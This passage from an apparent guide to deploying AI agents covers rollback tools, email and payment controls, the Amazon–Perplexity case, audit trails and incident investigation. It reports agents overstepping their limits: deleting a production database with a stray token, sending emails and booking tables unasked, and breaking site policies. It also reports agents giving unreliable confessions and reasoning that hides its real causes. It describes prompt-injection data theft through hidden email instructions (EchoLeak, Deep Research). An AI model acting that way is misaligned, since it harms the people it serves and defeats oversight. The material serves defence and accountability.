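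*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets database writes take effect immediately and reverses them in order if the task fails. It holds back actions such as emails until the end. In a test on 30 simulated retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, while most alternatives completed 0% to 7%. But a simpler method, returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the work, completed 53%, which is a statistical tie. The test is therefore better evidence for having a good recovery method than for choosing Atomix. Other programs can also read a write before Atomix reverses it, which creates the same dependent errors as the wrong country field.

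*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's file changes in a hidden copy until the whole task passes a check. In tests of five scripted failures, each run three times, Cordon rolled back in about four milliseconds and left no stray changes, and work could resume in all 15 runs. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and work could not resume in any run, partly because git ignores files it isn't tracking. Cordon slowed tasks when a person approved each risky action, from 26 seconds to 31 on average. The rollback test covered only files, so it provides little evidence about recovering a busy database.

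Sometimes an agent can't tell whether its write took effect. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task once normally and once with a fault in which the service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could do without it. Simply retrying duplicated a change in 53.3% of trials. In the database task, a rule against duplicate entries blocked the second attempt.

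Newer models did worse with simple retries. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21.5% of the tasks they could otherwise do, compared with 42.8% for the Llama models. When the researchers made every service recognise and ignore repeated requests, the newer models' recovery rate rose to 97.2%, which is strong evidence for putting the safeguard in the service. But this safeguard would not help with a change that stops halfway. In four tasks with that fault, simple retries never worked, and checking the state first succeeded 25.9% of the time.

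### Storage, delay and personal data

Hourly full copies of a 100-gigabyte database add up to 72 terabytes over 30 days. If each of the shop's writes takes one kilobyte in the log, the log grows by only about 5 gigabytes in the same period, so a weekly full copy plus the log costs much less to store. Restoring from them takes longer, because the database may have to replay up to a week of changes.

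Soft-deleted data also takes up disk space until the waiting period ends, so an agent told to free space may see no improvement and delete something else.

Backups can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. EU law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their data, but deleting a customer's row leaves copies in snapshots, logs and branches. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt, for example, keeps the full history even of deleted branches. Restoring an old backup can also put an erased customer's data back into the live database.

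The shop can set an expiry date for every backup. It can also keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the database and use it to repeat the erasures after a restore. Choosing the expiry date is harder, because the shop needed a snapshot more than three weeks old to repair the country fields, and that snapshot also held the details of everyone who had asked for erasure since it was taken.

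## Sending messages and calling outside services

A shop can restore its own database because it controls every copy of the data. It does not control a customer's inbox or a bank's ledger. Once an agent's message or request has taken effect there, the shop can only correct it or compensate for it. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, points out that a mistaken purchase may be refundable, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. (Miriam Vogel runs EqualAI, an organisation that promotes AI governance.)

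### How an email goes wrong

Suppose the lamp shop has two customers named J. Patel. The support agent searches by name, takes the first result and sends its reply about the broken lamp to the wrong customer. The reply is accurate, but it reveals the other customer's address and order. The shop can ask the recipient to delete the email, but it can't check whether they did.

An email to the right person can also disclose too much. Before replying, the agent reads the customer's record, which may include a note that staff suspect the customer of making false claims. If the agent quotes the note in its reply and copies in the lamp's manufacturer, the customer and the manufacturer both receive it.

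A false statement does harm because customers act on it. The agent might write that a $40 refund has arrived when the payment service has returned only "pending", or promise a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer. The shop can send a correction, but it may still have to pay, as Air Canada did after a tribunal held it responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice.

Mass sending multiplies any of these errors. An agent that mistakes one late parcel for a late shipment could tell 5,000 customers that their lamps are delayed. Correcting this takes another 5,000 emails, and some customers will already have cancelled. If enough recipients mark the messages as spam, mail services may start blocking the shop's other email.

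Agents also send messages that nobody asked for. Vogel cites the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, who said an AI assistant called Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. She described the email as innocuous, but the same permission would have let the assistant send a damaging one.

### The alleged email to the FBI

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's allegation that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. The evidence was screenshots from a Reddit discussion, which Katie Miller, another user, shared on X on 20 September 2026. Two days later, her post had more than 8.2 million views, but there was still no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent the email, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows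 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the allegation.

The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done. Even if genuine, they are weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", because a model can describe actions it never took. A copy of the email in the account's sent folder or a confirmation from the FBI would be much stronger evidence. ChatGPT's reported promise of "no more" unauthorised actions is not a safeguard, because text in a chat doesn't change what the Gmail connection permits.

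The user's settings affect whether ChatGPT asks for confirmation before acting in a connected app. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* lists options that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI warns that the last option carries elevated risk because supported actions may run without another confirmation, and leaves it out of the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review.

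According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude similarly asks for approval by default before it sends, answers or forwards a Gmail message. In Auto mode it can do these things without asking, unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". In a company account, the owners decide whether staff may switch off the approval step, so a deployer can keep it on for everyone instead of relying on each employee's choice.

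### Controls on outgoing email

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent writes drafts and a person sends them. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a customer-service agent that drafts an email and waits for approval. The reviewer sends the draft back with a new date for an event. Like other approval gates, this arrangement depends on the reviewer still paying attention after many messages.

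The reviewer must see the exact text of a message before approving it. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes ChatGPT holding an email until the writer clicked "Allow". The writer had to click "Details" to read the exact text, so a user in a hurry could easily approve the email without reading it.

Limits on recipients prevent many errors without any review. The shop can build an email tool that accepts a complaint number instead of an address. Ordinary software then looks up the customer who made that complaint, so the agent can't send a reply to the other J. Patel unless it has the wrong complaint. The agent also can't copy in the manufacturer. If it sometimes has to write to suppliers, it can have a second tool with a short list of approved addresses and no access to customer records.

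A delay before sending gives staff time to notice a mistake, and a volume cap limits how many messages go out in the meantime. Suppose the agent misreads a policy and starts writing 20 wrong emails a minute, and a clerk notices after 45 minutes. The table compares the results of using a 30-minute delay, a cap of one email a minute, and both together.

| Controls | Wrong emails delivered | Wrong emails the clerk can still cancel |
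|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 |
| 30-minute delay | 300 | 600 |
| Cap of one a minute | 45 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | 30 |

The cap helps more than the delay here, but it also slows replies. At one email a minute, the shop's 1,000 daily replies would take nearly 17 hours, and customers who complained at a busy time would wait longest. The shop could instead set the cap a little above its normal peak and alert a clerk whenever the agent reaches it.

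The deployer usually has to build the delay itself. Gmail lets a person cancel a message for up to 30 seconds after pressing "send", but a program that sends through Gmail's API gets no grace period. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway likewise offered a grace period in its dashboard but not in its API.

A line stating that an AI agent wrote the message, with a way to reach a person, helps recipients judge how far to rely on it and may get errors reported sooner. If a customer had complained after 10 minutes, all 200 wrong emails written by then would still have been held by the 30-minute delay. Disclosure doesn't make a false promise harmless, though, and it does little to help a customer who has received a stranger's address.

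### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction. For example, a complaint could include a sentence telling the agent to ignore the refund limit. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the attack works because a language model can't tell trusted instructions from untrusted data.

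The damage the attack can do depends on what else the agent can access. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. With all three, an attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted text that gets the agent to send them the private data. The shop's support agent has all three, since it reads customers' records, opens email from strangers and sends replies.

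Researchers have found this combination in widely used products. Insurance Journal (September 2025) reported that the security firm Radware had found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could have let attackers extract data from users' linked Gmail accounts. The attack used instructions hidden in emails and required no action from the victim, according to the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an AI-generated summary. OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware disclosed it.

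An agent can leak data through channels other than email. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a 2026 demonstration by Check Point Research in which ChatGPT retrieved a victim's email data and delivered it to the attacker's session, while answering the victim's question as usual. Blocking ChatGPT from sending email would not have prevented this. Each additional app the user connects, such as Google Drive or Microsoft Teams, gives a future attacker more to steal.

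Removing any one of the three elements prevents this kind of theft. The shop can't remove untrusted text, because the agent's job is to read complaints. It can restrict replies to the address on file, which stops an attacker from having the data sent elsewhere. But an attacker can also file a complaint as an ordinary customer and receive the reply at their own address. The shop therefore also needs to let the agent read only the records of the customer whose complaint is open. The attacker could then extract only their own data, plus any internal notes in their record.

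### How well the defences work

Many defences are designed to make the model resist planted instructions, or use a filter to detect them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Newer models may be more resistant, but a deployer should ask whether a low attack success rate comes from tests in which the attackers knew about the defence and kept trying.

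Defences outside the model, such as Progent's written rules for tool calls, limit what a successful injection can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a fixed plan before it sees any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a date or an address from that text. Ordinary software records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before passing it to a tool. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

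With this protection, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo simulation, while an undefended agent completed 84%. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for. If the shop lost the same seven percentage points, clerks would take over 70 more complaints a day. At six minutes each and $30 an hour, their time would cost $210 a day. This is a reasonable price for protecting 200,000 customers' records, but the shop might get most of the benefit for less by restricting recipients and records.

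CaMeL would also fit the shop awkwardly. It assumes a trusted user makes the request, but the shop's requests come from the complaints, which are the untrusted text. The shop would have to write the plan itself for each kind of complaint, which would make the agent more like a script.

An agent can also be misused without prompt injection. At the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti presented research showing that outsiders could use some companies' customer-service agents to send deceptive email from the companies' own addresses. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting such flaws. Heaton, whose consultancy sells reviews of this kind, sensibly concludes that each action needs its own check of who is really requesting it.

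### A booking across three companies

A task that involves payments and reservations may depend on several companies that share no database. To book a rental car, for example, a travel company's AI agent might charge the customer's card through a payment service, reserve the car with a rental firm and send a confirmation through an email service. No single database transaction covers all three steps, so if one fails, nothing automatically reverses the others.

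The first danger is that retrying after a timeout can repeat an action. Suppose the agent's software sends a payment service a request to charge $300 and waits 30 seconds for a response. The service charges the card, but a network fault loses the response. The software can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it tries again, the payment service treats the retry as a second valid request and charges another $300.

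An idempotency key prevents a retried request from charging a customer twice. The key is a label, such as "booking 8841, charge", that the software attaches to a request for a $300 payment. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first attempt. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of charging the card again, so the customer pays $300 however many times the software retries. In the *UndoBench* tests, the same kind of safeguard let newer models recover from nearly every lost confirmation.

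The protection works only if the retry uses the same key. If the language model generates a new key for each attempt, the service can't recognise the repeat. Ordinary software should therefore create the key once for each intended charge and save it before sending the first request. The key must also survive a restart, because an agent that starts the booking again would otherwise charge the card again. Some payment services discard keys after as little as 24 hours. After that, or with a service that doesn't support keys, the software should search for a charge with the booking number before trying again.

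Suppose the charge succeeds but the rental firm has no cars left. The software can take a compensating action, in this case a refund. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in 1987 and called a chain of such steps a saga.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $300 | Refund $300 | Two entries on the card statement, and possibly days without the money |
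| Reserve the car | Cancel the reservation | Any cancellation fee |
| Email the confirmation | Send a correction | The first email |

If the agent sent the confirmation before the reservation failed, the refund returns the money but the customer still has an email promising a car. A customer who boards a plane before reading the correction will find out at the rental desk that there is no reservation. The company may then have to pay for a taxi or a more expensive car, which no refund tool would do.

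A compensating action can also fail. A refund can time out just as a charge can, so it needs its own key to prevent the company from refunding the customer twice. If several attempts fail, the software should pass the booking to a person with a list of the steps that took effect.

The company can avoid much of this by changing the order of the steps. A merchant can usually place a hold on the money in a card payment and collect it later. The software can hold $300, reserve the car, collect the money and only then send the email. If there is no car, it releases the hold, and the customer has neither paid nor received a false confirmation.

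Compensation can be expensive even when it works. Vogel recounts a report that the investor Jason Yeh asked the assistant Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table instead, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. A read-only tool would have been enough for the search and would have avoided the fee.

### Spending caps and rate limits

A spending cap limits the loss when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the travel company's agent normally makes 20 bookings of $300 a day, the company could allow $500 per charge and $9,000 a day. A loop that keeps booking cars would then stop at $9,000. As with the shop's refund limit, the payment tool or the card issuer has to enforce the cap.

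Several agents that share a budget can overspend it if each one checks the balance separately. Suppose $1,000 remains and ten agents check at the same moment. Each finds enough money for a $900 booking, and together they spend $9,000. The software must check the balance and reserve the amount in one step, so that the second agent finds only $100 left. Restoring the day's budget after each refund is also risky, because an agent stuck in a loop of booking and cancelling could run up fees all night without reaching the cap.

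For some financial transactions, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* treats installing a plugin, authorising the provider account, confirming a transaction and executing it as separate steps. A user who has connected a trading account has therefore not yet approved any trade. The financial provider executes the transaction and can apply its own limits at that point.

Service providers also set rate limits, which restrict how many requests a program may make in a given time. When the agent exceeds one, the service refuses further requests for a while. The agent's software should wait longer after each refusal, since immediate retries add to the load. It should also not leave the model to find a way past the refusals, because an agent that finds another credential, as the one at PocketOS did, could use it to get around the limit.

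These limits protect the provider more than the deployer. Google's quotas apply to Claude's Gmail connector, for example, but a quota high enough for a busy office still allows hundreds of wrong emails.

### Whether a service lets agents in

A service may refuse to accept agents even when the deployer has a valid login and can pay. The leading dispute over this is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

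Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label to its requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from the store.

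The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the central finding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

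Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use its customers have accepted. The August ruling concerned a temporary order and the hacking claims, so it doesn't settle whether Amazon can enforce those conditions.

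Amazon's reasons are partly about security and partly commercial. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which matters more to Amazon's sales than to its customers' safety.

Banks have similar concerns. Vogel reports that personal agents have been operating inside online bank accounts, and that one, without authorisation, called a bank to file a complaint. The head of JPMorgan Chase said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and Schwab is blocking unauthorised ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were not cyberattacks.

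Agents can break a site's rules without anyone intending it. In September 2026 the AI research lab Transluce said that agents had used US government websites in unintended ways and had sometimes violated explicit usage policies. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that some of the agents appeared to come from OpenAI, but Transluce could not clearly attribute all of the activity to the company. OpenAI's review found that its models had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and it found no sign of a compromise.

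The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is less favorable to deployers than to Perplexity. If the user is the one who accesses the store, a company that sends an agent to buy supplies through its own account may itself be breaking the store's terms, and it could lose the account. The company can check the terms before connecting an agent, use an official API where the service offers one, and have the agent identify itself. If a site still refuses access, the tool should stop trying and pass the purchase to an employee.

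## Keeping records that show what happened

An audit trail is a protected record of who authorised an action, what the agent did and what resulted. Each company involved in a refund or booking sees only its own part, so the deployer needs a trail that connects the parts.

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp writes again three weeks later to say that the agent promised $80 but only $40 arrived. To find out what happened, someone at the shop has to answer six questions.

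| Question | Record that answers it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The complaint, with the sender's address and customer number | The shop |
| What instructions and data did the agent receive? | The standing instruction in force that day, and every email and record the agent read | The shop or the agent provider |
| Which model and settings ran? | The exact model version, its settings and the version of the software around it | The agent provider |
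| Which credential did the agent use? | The token's identification number and scope | The shop and the service provider |
| What did the service do? | The service's response and its own log | The service provider |
| Who approved the action? | The person's name or the rule's version, and what the approval screen displayed | The shop |

These records have to show the circumstances at the time the agent acted. The shop may have rewritten its standing instruction since then, so the current version is weak evidence. For an approval, the records have to show what the manager saw, which might be a full list of changes or only a one-line summary.

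### The entry for one refund

The shop's software should write the audit trail, because a model can describe a tool call it never made. An entry for the $40 refund might look like this.

| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 90412 | Shows whether an entry is missing |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Task identifier | T-5183 | Links every log the task touches |
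| Requester | Customer 3310, email M-7719 | Shows who asked |
| Agent and principal | support-agent-2, for the shop | Shows who acted, and on whose behalf |
| Model and settings | Model version, randomness setting, software version 6.1 | Lets an investigator rerun the step |
| Material received | Standing instruction 14, email M-7719, saved copies of the customer and order records | Shows what the agent had to go on |
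| Tool call | Refund $40.00 on order A-20417, item 1 | Gives the exact request |
| Approval | Rule 9 (under $100, order matches complaint), no person | Shows what let the request through |
| Credential | Token 88, refunds up to $100, expires 10:51 | Shows which permission the agent used |
| Idempotency key | T-5183-refund-1 | Finds the refund in the payment service's log |
| Response | Refund RF-60022, "pending" | Shows what the service reported |
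| Previous entry's hash | 9c41… | Ties this entry to the one before |
| This entry's hash | e07b… | Reveals later changes |

The entry gives the token's number but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token to issue refunds. The software should also write a short entry before it sends the request. If the software crashes while waiting for a response, the investigator can see from that entry that they need to ask the payment service whether the refund went through. When the money arrives days later, the software adds a new entry under T-5183 without changing the old one.

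To settle the complaint about $80, the investigator searches for T-5183 and reads the email the agent sent. If the email promised $80, the saved instruction and order record may show where that number came from.

### Matching the logs of three systems

The database and the payment service keep their own logs, which are better evidence of what happened inside them than the agent's log. The shop can match all three if the same identifier appears in each. In PostgreSQL, the agent's software can set a connection's application name to T-5183, and an administrator can have the database print that name on every log line. The payment service already stores the idempotency key. If a service doesn't accept an outside identifier, the shop can save the reference number the service returns.

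Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time and amount. At 1,000 refunds a day, many of them for similar sums, the investigator can easily pair the wrong entries if the two systems' clocks differ by a couple of minutes. Matching can also reveal a refund that the payment service lists but the shop's log lacks, which means either the logging failed or somebody used the credential outside the agent's normal software.

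If an agent uses a person's credentials, the database records that person's name for every change either of them makes. An investigator who finds 4,100 accounts altered under a manager's login can't tell from that log whether the manager or the agent changed them, and an innocent manager may be unable to prove their innocence. At PocketOS the agent used a token that Crane had created, so Railway's records would presumably point to Crane's account. Giving each agent its own identity avoids this problem, as long as the log also records who delegated the task.

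### Making later changes visible

Someone who approved a mistake may want to edit the log, and an agent with wide access could damage it by accident. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted, at least until a set date.

An administrator may still find a way around the storage rules, so the shop can also chain the entries cryptographically. A hash function turns any text into a short string. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text that gives the same one. Each entry's hash covers the entry's own content and the hash before it:

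hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose an administrator changes $40 to $80 in entry 90412. The entry no longer matches its hash. If the administrator recalculates that hash, entry 90413 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with full control could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. The shop can guard against this by sending the latest hash and entry number to an outside party every hour, because a rewritten chain would not match the outside copy. The entry number also shows whether someone has deleted entries from the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

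Someone can still rewrite entries made since the last hourly copy. The chain also can't restore the original text of a changed entry; that requires a second copy of the log. It protects false entries just as well as true ones. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi include a hash-chained log in their untested design.

### Finding the cause

A complete log shows what an agent did, but an investigator still needs a method for working out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts one from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. The paper sorts the causes into three types, which the PocketOS deletion illustrates.

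| Type of cause | What it covers | At PocketOS | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, built-in instructions, the software around the model | Cursor's rule named destructive git commands but not storage deletion | Documentation, change logs, logs from each software component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A credential mismatch, a stray token with wide powers, an API with no confirmation step | The user's request, what the agent read, the tools' permissions, state and errors |
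| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | Treating the volume as part of staging, and deleting it instead of asking | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

"Cognitive" describes visible flaws in what the agent produced and doesn't assume a human-like mind. The types can overlap, and the model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three. Separating them is useful mainly because different parties can fix them. Cursor can change its rules, Railway can change its API, and PocketOS can remove the token, regardless of what the model was doing when it guessed.

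Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, a description of each tool, and activity logs with private details removed. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the same version of the model to recreate the incident.

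Public reports rarely contain this material. Incident databases depend on public accounts, but companies hold the prompts and reasoning, have little incentive to publish them, and may worry about liability if they do. As a result, summaries tend to give only one cause. The OECD monitor's summary of PocketOS attributes the incident to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, and mentions neither the token nor the missing confirmation step.

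Ezell and colleagues illustrate this problem with EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories don't show whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or correctly identified them as outside text and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might prevent misidentification, but it would do little if the model had already identified the source correctly.

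The framework is still a proposal. EchoLeak is its only worked case, and nobody has shown that two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion about one incident.

### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS and Replit deletions, the agents wrote confessions that news reports quoted widely. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", and Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked and called its deletion a "catastrophic failure", a phrase Fortune put in its headline.

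*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews literature that divides accounts into financial accounts, which give detailed information to a fixed standard, and narrative accounts, which excuse or justify conduct. An audit entry resembles a financial account, while a confession is a narrative account that an investigator has to check against the records.

| Claim in the PocketOS confession | Record that could test it |
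|---|---|
| Nobody asked for a deletion | Crane's messages to the agent |
| The agent did not read Railway's documentation | The list of pages and files it opened |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | The list of its requests to Railway |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect staging only | Reasoning written before the request, if any survives |

The first three claims are about events, and a good log would show what happened without the confession. The guess is the only claim about the agent's reasons, and it is the hardest to test. The confession also doesn't mention the token.

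A confession, like any other reply, is text the model generates from the conversation so far. The conversation doesn't record the computation that led to the deletion, so the model can easily give a plausible reason instead of the real one.

The user's tone also affects the agent's answer. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that agents run on the same "obsequious" models as consumer chatbots. In a later case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent told the professor "You're right to be angry" and blamed its "own carelessness". Another agent deleted 48,000 files and wrote "I broke something" (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). Such apologies would fit almost any deletion and contain no details that an investigator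 could check.

In experiments, models have given wrong accounts of how they work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process inside the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because it cannot be a response to the user's anger about the result. It can still be incomplete. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and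 DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A suspicious email may therefore have caused an agent's action even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it.

Written reasoning can still give an investigator a strong lead. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it, although penalising such statements taught models to hide them. Anthropic also found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 could detect a concept researchers had planted in its internal state, though only about 20% of the time. Companies have since replaced all these models, and the rates for current ones may differ.

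Rerunning an agent's step reveals more about why it acted than asking the agent does. Suppose an agent requested a deletion, and an investigator gives the same model version the same text 100 times. If it requests the deletion in 40 of those runs, but in only 2 of 100 runs with one suspicious email removed, that is strong evidence that the email mattered, whatever explanation the model gives. Anthropic used a similar method in its review of cybersecurity incidents, when it ran a test with an edited transcript. The method works only if somebody saved the full text and settings, and if the developer still runs that version of the model.

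A company can often prevent a repeat without knowing why the agent acted as it did. According to Fortune, Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Those changes would help whether or not anything like panic had occurred.

### How many organisations keep such records

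Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi misattribute two widely usable figures on monitoring. They report that 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic end to end and 17% monitor exchanges between agents, and credit a March 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group concerned with AI agent security. The article they cite, Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), describes a briefing from the consortium but contains neither figure. The only number it credits to EY concerns financial losses from AI failures.

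Both percentages come from Akto, a company that sells security software for AI agents. *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* (Vineet), on Akto's site, gives them in nearly the same words. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the 38% in December 2025, three months before the supposed survey. The respondents were just over 100 security leaders, according to Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025). Even with a random sample of 100, the 38% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and people who answer a security vendor's survey are unlikely to be a random sample.

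As a rough check, the larger survey in Netskope's *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026) asked 1,253 cybersecurity professionals whether their organisation could prevent an AI agent from taking a risky action.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, before it happens | 9% |
| Some actions, but not all | 24% |
| No, we would see it only in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| No, we have no visibility into agent actions | 32% |

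Netskope, which also sells security software, summarises this as 91% discovering what an agent did only afterwards. That is wrong, because 24% can block some actions in advance and 32% might never discover what an agent did. Some of the 32% may have no agents in production to monitor, since 10% of respondents said their organisation prohibits agents and 34% said it only experiments with them.

Other figures vary with the question asked. Netskope found that 36% of organisations cannot see traffic between machines. *The Era of Agentic Security is Here* (Schwake, 2026), written for Salt Security, another vendor, puts the share at 48.9% and adds that these organisations cannot monitor their agents. The research firm IDC (2026) argues that often no record exists of what an agent did.

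An organisation can also have logs it cannot use. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 survey in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. Their secondhand numbers need checking, because they report in one place that 47.1% of deployed agents are actively monitored and in another that 47.1% are not.

None of these surveys asked whether someone could use the logs to answer the six questions about the lamp refund. Fewer organisations therefore probably have a full audit trail than report some monitoring, but nobody has measured how many have one.

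### What to keep, and for how long

Storage is the smallest obstacle for a shop. If each entry takes two kilobytes, the support agent's 4,000 daily tool calls add up to about three gigabytes a year. Saving everything the model receives takes more room, because the software resends the whole conversation at every step. In a coding task of 100 steps, with text that grows evenly to 500 kilobytes, saving the full input each time takes about 25 megabytes. Saving each new piece once, with a note of the order, takes half a megabyte.

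Privacy is harder to manage. A full log is a second copy of customers' emails, addresses and complaints, and more people may be able to read it than can read the original database. It also shows what employees asked the agent to do, which a manager could misuse to monitor them. Logs can expose credentials too. A complete transcript from PocketOS could have contained the working token that the agent found. The shop's software can remove tokens and card numbers before saving anything, but an automatic filter will miss some and may also remove the detail that explains an error.

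Erasing a customer's data must not break the chain of hashes. The shop can keep the customer's email in a separate file and put only the file's hash in the audit entry, so the chain can still be verified after the file is deleted. Since someone could guess a short text and test it against the hash, the software should add a random string to the text before hashing it and delete that string along with the file.

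Secrecy limits what the deployer can record. An agent provider might not reveal its built-in instructions, and some model developers supply only a summary of the model's reasoning. A deployer that wants access to this material after an incident has to negotiate for it before signing the contract.

The deployer also can't count on other companies to keep their copies of the records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. These limits protect confidential data, but an investigator who starts more than 30 days after an incident may find only the deployer's records.

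Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it when an incident needs investigation or the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. The shop might keep the short entries for two years and the full text for 90 days, and suspend deletion for any task under dispute. If a customer first complained after six months, the shop could still show which order received a refund, how much it was and which rule allowed it, but not what the customer's email had said.

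## Who owns an agent's error within and between companies

An audit trail can show that an agent refunded the wrong customer and which rule let the refund through, but people may still disagree about whose error it was. Someone who asks who "owns" an error may want to know who has to repair it, who has to explain it, who could have prevented it or who pays for it.

Suppose the lamp shop's support agent confuses the two customers named J. Patel, sends the $40 refund to the wrong one, and marks the complaint as settled.

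| Sense of "owning" the error | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing it | Payment service | Only the payment service can cancel a refund that is still pending |
| Explaining it | Agent provider | It holds the record of what the agent searched for and read |
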